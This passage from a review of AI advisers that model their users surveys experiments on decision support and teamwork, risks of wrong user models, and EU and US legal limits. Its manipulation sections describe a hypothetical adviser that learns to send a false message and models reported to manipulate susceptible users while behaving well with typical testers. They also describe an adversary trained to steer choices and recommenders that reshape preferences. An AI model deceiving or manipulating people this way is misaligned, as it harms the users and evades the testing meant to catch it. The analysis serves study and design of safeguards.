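The recommendations themselves probably did not produce all of this gain. In a third of the decisions, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Participants who settled on their answer during the video were right 64% of the time in the condition with recommendations and 55% with facts alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation only 16 times, too few to explain the whole gain, and chance may have contributed. The more practical finding for a real adviser is that advice can arrive after the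 decision if it waits for complete information.

### Advisers that model a team

The Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams programme (ASIST), funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested AI advisers with a theory of mind on teams of three people. Each team carried out missions in the video game Minecraft while an adviser watched and sent messages about their teamwork.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning*, built one of these advisers. It relied on measures from other programs rather than observing the rescue itself. These measures included the players' anxiety, their trust in one another and how many requests for help went unanswered. The adviser used them to estimate qualities such as the team's motivation and coordination, then chose the message that should improve those qualities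 most. For instance, it might congratulate a player or point out that someone was ignoring requests. The researchers set the links in the model by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

The 13 teams with this adviser had the lowest mission scores of any group in the programme, but the highest rating for collective effort, above even the teams with a human adviser. The low scores are hard to interpret because these teams generally had weaker game skills at the start, and their adviser sent the fewest messages and had no model of the task. Advice on teamwork may also help little in this task, since the human adviser did not significantly improve scores over having no adviser.

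Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after each type of message. After the adviser reported that a player was ignoring requests, the player ignored them less often in 12 of 18 missions. This is weak evidence that the message worked, because the adviser sent it when the problem was bad, and bad spells often end without help. After a reminder to help a teammate with several unanswered requests, behaviour improved in only two of 20 missions.

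*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 missions by 276 people from a later, much larger ASIST experiment. Teams defused bombs with coloured tools, and each player could carry only two of the three colours, so some bombs needed two people. Two advisers, RITA and ATLAS, sent pop-up advice about teamwork but never told players where to go. The analysis found no clear improvement over what human-only teams might be expected to score.

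The study mainly examined how different types of team saw their adviser. The researchers classified teams by their potential for the task, based on gaming experience and sense of direction, and by their potential for teamwork, based on social skills and attitudes to groups. Teams strong in both gave their advisers the highest ratings. Teams that scored well rated themselves more highly, but their score had no significant effect on how they rated the adviser, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether an adviser helped.

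The advisers had no memory of earlier missions, so veterans got the same simple advice as beginners. Because people played repeatedly, one of them 131 times, the 1,095 missions are much weaker evidence than 1,095 separate teams would be.

### Detecting that teammates have different plans

Seo and colleagues had more success with Socratic, which looks only for teammates following incompatible plans. In one of its two tasks, two players have to carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Each box needs both players, but they can't talk and can see only part of the area. If they head for different boxes, both waste time.

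In the first experiment, 40 people played while marking on the screen where they intended to go next. Socratic used these games and only 30% of the marks to learn how people with a given intention behave and how their intentions change. To check the model, the researchers gave it an intention and let it play. It completed the intended step 79% of the time in the box task and 58% in a flood-rescue task. In most of its failures, it completed no step.

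During a game, Socratic infers both teammates' current intentions, x̂, from their moves. It then compares the expected score *g* under those intentions with the expected score under the best shared plan, x*, and speaks only if

$$g(x^* \mid s) - g(\hat x \mid s) > c + \delta$$

Here *c* is the penalty for interrupting and δ is a safety margin. In the box task, *c* was 1 and δ was 5, so Socratic interrupted only when it expected to save more than about six time steps. Unlike Li and colleagues' rule, this rule takes into account how much a mistake matters. Socratic also calculates the values by assuming that people will carry out the plan the way people usually do, much as the value-aware chess adviser does. When it interrupts, it pauses the game and recommends a plan, without explaining what went wrong.

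In the second experiment, Seo and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to play with or without Socratic:

| Task | Score without Socratic | Score with Socratic | Interruptions per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving boxes | 78.6 | 90.8 | 3.9 |
| Flood rescue (out of 7 victims) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Seo and colleagues report p-values below .001 and .01, but with 30 people per group, these differences and spreads would give p-values of about .007 and .06. They probably counted each person's three games as independent, which makes the flood result in particular look more certain than it is.

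Every participant's teammate was a robot whose behaviour the researchers had programmed, so the experiment did not test whether Socratic can align two people. Socratic also had a view of the whole area, which the player lacked, so some of the gain may have come from that extra information and not from inferring intentions. Adding a group that saw the teammate's position on a map but received no coaching would show how much of the gain came from the information.

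### Feeling understood without doing better

A theory of mind can also leave performance unchanged. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that was a teammate instead of an adviser. In each game, it made burgers with a person in a shared kitchen, following rules that a language model, GPT-4o mini, adjusted during play. In half of the games, the language model also regularly summarised the person's habits and plans and used the summaries to coordinate with them. The 68 participants played with both versions without knowing how they differed. Some pairs could exchange messages, some could send them in only one direction, and some could not send any.

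The summary made no significant difference to the best scores. Without messages, for example, pairs averaged 180.8 points with the summary and 177.2 without it. But when the program used the summary, people agreed more strongly that it understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation. When asked what gave them this impression, they mostly described how well its actions fitted theirs.

The researchers had first tested the summary with a computer-controlled partner, and the average score was 136 points with it and 115.5 without. They call that improvement significant, but each version played only ten games, and a gap that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time. So the summary may never have improved play much, and a stronger language model might write a more useful one.

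Two-way messaging lowered scores. Players were busy cooking, and most sent less than one message per game on average. When the program could send messages, most players said they found it hard to pay attention to them. Pop-up advice in a fast task has the same problem, which Socratic avoided by pausing the game.

### A memory game meant for patients

Andriella and colleagues designed their card-matching robot for people who do memory exercises, including people with cognitive decline. They had earlier used therapists' demonstrations to teach a robot how much help to give older adults with mild cognitive impairment. But the later version, which has a user model and gives reasons, has been tested only on visitors to a technology fair, whose average age was 26. The researchers excluded four people whose performance was far from the rest. This is a common precaution, but among patients, unusually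 poor players may be the ones who most need help.

The robot's policy fits in a printed table of 48 states, each combining the stage of the game, the last help given and the result of the last card. In each state, the robot can say nothing or name the column, the row or the exact card. It learned the policy by Q-learning with simulated players who forgot cards over time and accepted every hint. Before the first card of a turn, the reward for saying nothing was 50 times the reward for the mildest hint, if the player needed the same number of flips to find a match. The robot therefore left players alone while they did well and helped more after mistakes. In simulation, this help reduced the average game from about 48 moves to 42.

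At the fair, players with the user-modelling robot finished faster and with less help. For patients, though, the exercise is meant to maintain memory and attention, not to be finished quickly, and a well-chosen hint may spare them the effort that maintains those abilities. A trial with patients would need to test their memory without the robot, preferably weeks later. It should also examine how they react to the reasons the robot gives, since "You have seen shark several times" might discourage someone worried about forgetting.

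The table shows which parts of the method each study included:

| Study | User model | Learned policy | Explanation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 | None | AI Clinician | Feature importance, or ranked alternatives | More confidence, no visible change in agreement |
| Nagendran and colleagues | None | AI Clinician | Feature importance | Advice shifted doses, explanation added nothing |
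| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | None | Treatments ranked by predicted risk of death | None described | Best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, 47.1% unaided |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | None | None (simulated advice) | Key facts and risk estimates | Better decisions with facts and recommendations |
| Pynadath and colleagues | Hand-built model of the team | None (planning) | None | Lowest scores, highest collective effort |
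| *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* | Advisers designed to have a theory of mind | None described | None described | No clear improvement in scores |
| Seo and colleagues | Intentions, learned from 40 people | None (plans rated with a learned model of play) | None beyond a general remark | Higher scores in both tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written summary of the person's habits | None (rules adjusted by a language model) | Short messages in some groups | Same scores, people felt better understood |
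| Andriella and colleagues | Simple rule based on cards already seen | Q-learning, for the amount of help | Reason based on the player's moves | Faster games with less help, not tested on patients |

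## Wrong user models, manipulation and legal limits

An adviser that times its advice by predicting mistakes will sometimes predict wrongly. Suppose a user errs in 10% of rounds, and the user model flags 80% of her errors and 10% of her correct choices. In 100 rounds, it flags eight of her ten errors and nine of her 90 correct choices. She therefore gets an alert in 17% of rounds, and 53% of those alerts are needless.

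This model is right in 89% of rounds. A model that always predicted a correct choice would be right in 90% and would never help anyone. The 86.4% accuracy of Li and colleagues' user model is therefore weak evidence about how many of its alerts users needed.

The share of needless alerts depends heavily on how often the user errs:

| Rounds with an error | Rounds with an alert | Share of alerts that are needless |
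| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 53% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 86% |

The model performs equally well in every row, but the alerts get worse because the user improves. An adviser that teaches well therefore needs to raise its alert threshold as she learns.

If the expert policy is right, a needless alert recommends what the user was about to do anyway. It wastes her attention, and in Steyvers and Mayer's simulation such messages also made users less likely to follow later advice. An alert is more dangerous when the policy is wrong and the user is right, for example because she has seen the collapsed stairwell. The user model correctly predicts that she will depart from the policy, so the adviser urges her to make a mistake. A more accurate user model would cause more of these harmful alerts.

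### When silence misleads

The model in the example misses two errors in every 100 rounds. Only 2.4% of silent rounds contain an error, so the user could reasonably take silence as a sign that she hasn't made one. But the misses may cluster. If both fall in a situation that comes up in ten of the 100 rounds, and the adviser is always silent there, she errs in 20% of those rounds with no warning. She might have checked more carefully without an adviser.

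The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) counts this as a form of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. People can follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt came. An adviser could reduce the second risk by showing whether it gave no prompt because it predicts a good choice or because it has too little data to tell.

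### People the model describes badly

A user model can also be wrong because the person has changed. If the observation window holds the last 40 rounds, a habit stays in the data for up to 40 rounds after the user drops it. In the meantime, the adviser may warn her about a mistake she no longer makes.

Some users differ from the people whose records the designers used. Suppose one user in ten belongs to a group that was rare in those records, and for this group the model flags only 50% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct choices. With the same 10% error rate, these users get an alert in 32% of rounds, and 84% of their alerts are needless. Across all users, the share of needless alerts rises only from 53% to 58%, so the overall figure doesn't show how much worse the model works for this group.

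A model that learns only from the user's own choices avoids attributing other people's habits to the user. However, it starts with no data, and designers still choose its settings by testing it on particular people.

### Users who know that a system is modelling them

Someone who knows how an adviser works can deliberately behave in ways that change its advice. A rescuer who dislikes pop-ups could tackle a few low-stakes bombs alone until the adviser infers that she takes time into account and shows her fewer pop-ups. A rescuer who wants more hints could deliberately make some minor mistakes.

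*Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Peltola, Celikok and colleagues, 2018) studies a cooperative version of this. The system tries to find a target word by asking the user whether other words are relevant to it. If the target is "violin" and the system asks about "guitar", a user might say yes to steer it towards instruments, even if she considers the two words only loosely related. A system that interprets her answer literally will overestimate how closely they are related.

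Their strategic user model assumes that she plans ahead, using her own idea of how the system will react. It applies the softmax rule from inverse planning, with the value of an answer depending on which words the system will probably ask about next. Because not everyone plans this way, the system mixes two models:

$$p(a) = \alpha\,p_{\text{strategic}}(a) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{straightforward}}(a)$$

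It learns α, the weight on strategic behaviour, at the same time as it learns what she wants.

In simulations, treating strategic users as strategic improved the search, but treating straightforward users as strategic made it markedly worse. The mixture of the two models performed nearly as well as the better model in both cases. Peltola and colleagues then tested the system on ten university researchers, with 15 questions for each of 20 target words. The mixture found more relevant words than the straightforward model, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. Peltola's team say they can't tell whether the users' understanding of the system produced this gain.

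These users wanted the system to succeed, but a worker who fears that her employer will read the user model has a reason to mislead it. Neither part of the mixture represents deliberately misleading behaviour.

### From prediction to persuasion

If a company replaced the expert policy in Li and colleagues' adviser with one trained to maximise the company's sales, the rest of the system would work unchanged. The company could then use the user model to find the message most likely to change a user's mind.

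An adviser can drift in this direction without a hostile owner if its designers reward it for adherence. Take the rescuer who misjudges the travel time and the sociable one who values company at 20 points. Once they know that the trip takes three extra hours, the softmax rule from the earlier example gives these chances of going alone. Suppose also that a false message works equally well on both:

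| Message | Misinformed rescuer goes alone | Sociable rescuer goes alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Your teammates need three extra hours" (true) | 73% | 27% |
| "Your teammates have asked you to stop calling" (false) | 90% | 90% |

An adviser rewarded for adherence would learn to send the false message. It would gain most from deceiving the sociable rescuer, who had no mistake to correct. Rewarding it for points instead wouldn't solve this, because going alone also earns more points. The designers would need to restrict what the adviser can say, for instance to statements they have checked.

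Language models have learned a similar strategy in simulation. Marcus Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved appropriately with the rest. A designer who tested such a system on typical users would probably miss the manipulation.

How well a system persuades someone may depend less on what it knows about them than on the reward used to train it. In experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalising messages had little effect. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Personalisation could work better for quick decisions in a game than for political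 opinions, because a user model can identify one specific misjudgement in the game.

### An adversary trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how far a program can steer people's choices when it is explicitly trained to do so. They first trained a neural network to imitate people's recorded choices, then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network, and finally tested the adversary on new people.

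In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary set which squares would pay before each choice, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square overall. The 157 participants chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The adversary rewarded the target early on, then assigned most of the other square's rewards to rounds when participants were unlikely to choose it, so they rarely saw them.

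The adversary did much better with a more accurate user model. Against the simulated people, the adversary trained on human choices reached 76.4%, while one trained against a standard learning algorithm reached 58.1%.

Their other two tasks also worked as intended:

- People had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. By rearranging the order of the shapes, the adversary raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7, without any information about the individual player.
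- People invested money with the adversary, which could repay as much as it liked. It repaid generously at first to win their trust, then cut its repayments, and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. When the researchers rewarded it for equal earnings instead, the same method made the outcome fairer.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, whereas an adviser controls only its messages. The 70% figure is therefore not an estimate of what advice can do, and people might resist more with larger sums at stake. But an adviser still has some of the same control, because it decides when to speak and which reasons to show. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted decisions, describes an attack that works through timing alone. In experiments, people often failed to notice when someone had manipulated an AI system's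 explanations to influence them.

### When advice changes what the user wants

Judging the adviser by how well the user satisfies her own preferences does not work as a safeguard if the adviser can change those preferences. With four hours left, the sociable rescuer values calling at 50 points and going alone at 40. Suppose that repeated messages about self-reliance remove her liking for company, so that calling is now worth 30 to her. Going alone is then 10 points worse than calling by her old preferences but 10 points better by her new ones.

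*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where the system's actions can change the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the reward depends on θ, the usual objective of maximising total reward is incomplete until someone chooses which θ to use when evaluating the reward.

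One option is to judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks do roughly this. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system scores higher by converting him. They also prove, for a simple class of tasks, that a system planning far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person if the change makes them easier to please.

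The alternatives have their own faults. Judging a system by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. A therapy chatbot, for example, could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts the client once endorsed. Judging it by the person's final preferences permits any influence the person ends up approving of. Planning only one step ahead rules out slow persuasion but favours clickbait, which attracts people now and disappoints them later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

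Users' values will not change much over twelve short bomb games, but the problem matters more for an adviser that someone consults about health or money for years.

### Telling informing from steering

Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing a person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would under an "inaction policy", in which the system does nothing. Cognitive states include beliefs, so correcting the rescuer's estimate of the travel time counts as influence, and good teaching would fail any test that rules out influence.

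They also propose a stricter standard, "unambiguous desirability". The adviser's policy π must be at least as good as inaction by the lights of every version of the person who could result:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \ge EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Persuading the sociable rescuer to stop liking company fails this test because her old self would object. The test's weakness is that every possible self has a veto, including one produced by manipulation. When the selves disagree strongly, the system can pass only by saying nothing. If the designers count false beliefs as part of how she evaluates actions, the test could even forbid correcting her belief about the travel time, since the misinformed rescuer expects to be worse off going alone.

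A more practical test is whether advice leads the rescuer to the choice she would make if she had all the relevant facts. Advice to go alone passes for the misinformed rescuer, who would go alone if she had the facts, but fails for the sociable rescuer, who would still call. The test also rules out messages that are true but one-sided, such as telling the misinformed rescuer only that joint defusals earn more. To apply it, the adviser must separate her beliefs from her preferences, which is often impossible from her behaviour alone.

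Designers could also check whether a message still works when users can see why the adviser chose it. A message about travel time should still work with the note "We mention this because you may be underestimating it", but a message about teammates' feelings probably wouldn't with the note "We mention this because you hate letting people down". An experiment could randomly show such notes to some users and not others. This test would be imperfect, because some people would resent an honest note about their mistakes, and others respond to flattery even when they recognise it.

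### The privacy of inferred mental states

A user model may contain facts that the user never disclosed and may not know about herself. Zhu and colleagues' assistant estimates users' forgetting, Buçinca and colleagues' advisers used need for cognition, and those of Pynadath and colleagues used players' anxiety. An estimate of forgetting could reveal cognitive decline, and an insurer or employer might want it for reasons unrelated to the advice.

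The inferred user model can also be wrong in ways that are hard to dispute. A missing arrow in the model may mean only that the adviser has seen too few rounds, but a manager could take it to mean that the user ignores time pressure. Designers can limit the damage by keeping the model on the user's own device, deleting it after the task, and storing the uncertainty with each estimate. Letting the user see and correct the model would also help, but it would make strategic behaviour easier.

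### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The false message in the bomb game would probably be legal, since losing a few points isn't significant harm, but using a patient's memory loss to sell her unsuitable investments probably wouldn't be. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour in effect as well as those meant to do so, so designers whose adviser learned to deceive by itself may not be able to defend themselves by saying they meant well.

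*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed parts of the EU AI Act but did not suspend its existing bans, as the law firm Steptoe notes in its summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

| Requirement of the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| No harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| People must know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
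| Human oversight of high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The disclosure rule requires the adviser to identify itself as AI but does not require it to reveal that it keeps a model of the user. The marking rule matters mainly for advisers that use a language model to generate explanations.

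Human oversight means that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A user who receives only advice can already override it. An adviser that removes options, like the one by Straitouri and colleagues, would probably need a way to restore them. A system in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only minor preparatory work, unless it profiles people. A workplace adviser with a user model is therefore unlikely to be exempt if its purpose falls within a listed use, such as monitoring workers' performance.

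Systems already on the market when these rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Under the Act, the person affected by a decision has the right to an explanation. If a loan officer rejects an applicant on the advice of a high-risk system, the applicant can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender would need a record of the recommendation and of whether the officer followed it. The article granting this right falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out. But it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

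### Data protection and profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, health, preferences or behaviour. Building a model of an identifiable user fits this definition. The operator needs a legal basis for it, must tell the user what it is for, and must generally give her access to her data and correct errors in it. Estimates that reveal something about her health need stronger grounds, such as explicit consent.

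The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Leaving the decision to a person usually avoids this restriction, but not always. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an advisory system whose recommendations loan officers nearly always follow.

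In 2025 the court added that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) might be sufficient. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, so designers may want to check its current wording.

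Privacy law can make it harder to find groups that a user model serves badly, because it restricts the data on ethnicity or disability that the check may require. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow more companies to use such data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions, which include considering synthetic data first, using the sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and deleting it in good time.

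### What US law requires of clinical advice

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
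- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how the agency interprets these conditions. For the last condition, it recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data.

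The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency would not enforce device rules against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within 24 hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also from a law firm, Covington, notes that the agency has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

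The AI Clinician would probably not qualify for the exemption. It recommends a specific dose for patients in intensive care, often where doctors disagree about treatment, and the FDA tolerates single recommendations only when just one option is clinically appropriate. The feature chart in Sivaraman and colleagues' study would also be a poor basis for review, because it didn't explain the choice of treatment. A system that fails the conditions isn't banned, but it generally falls under the FDA's rules for devices. Software that advises patients, such as a medical version of Andriella and colleagues' memory game, can't use this exemption.

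A user model adds a complication that the guidance doesn't discuss. If an adviser recommends a simpler treatment because it predicts that this doctor will mishandle the follow-up to a better one, that prediction is part of the basis for the recommendation. The adviser would probably have to show the prediction to let the doctor review that basis.

The rules for newer systems are not yet settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, responded with *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which describes the proposed framework as rating devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. An advisory system could rate low on independence because a doctor makes the final decision, even if doctors follow nearly all of its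 advice without checking it.
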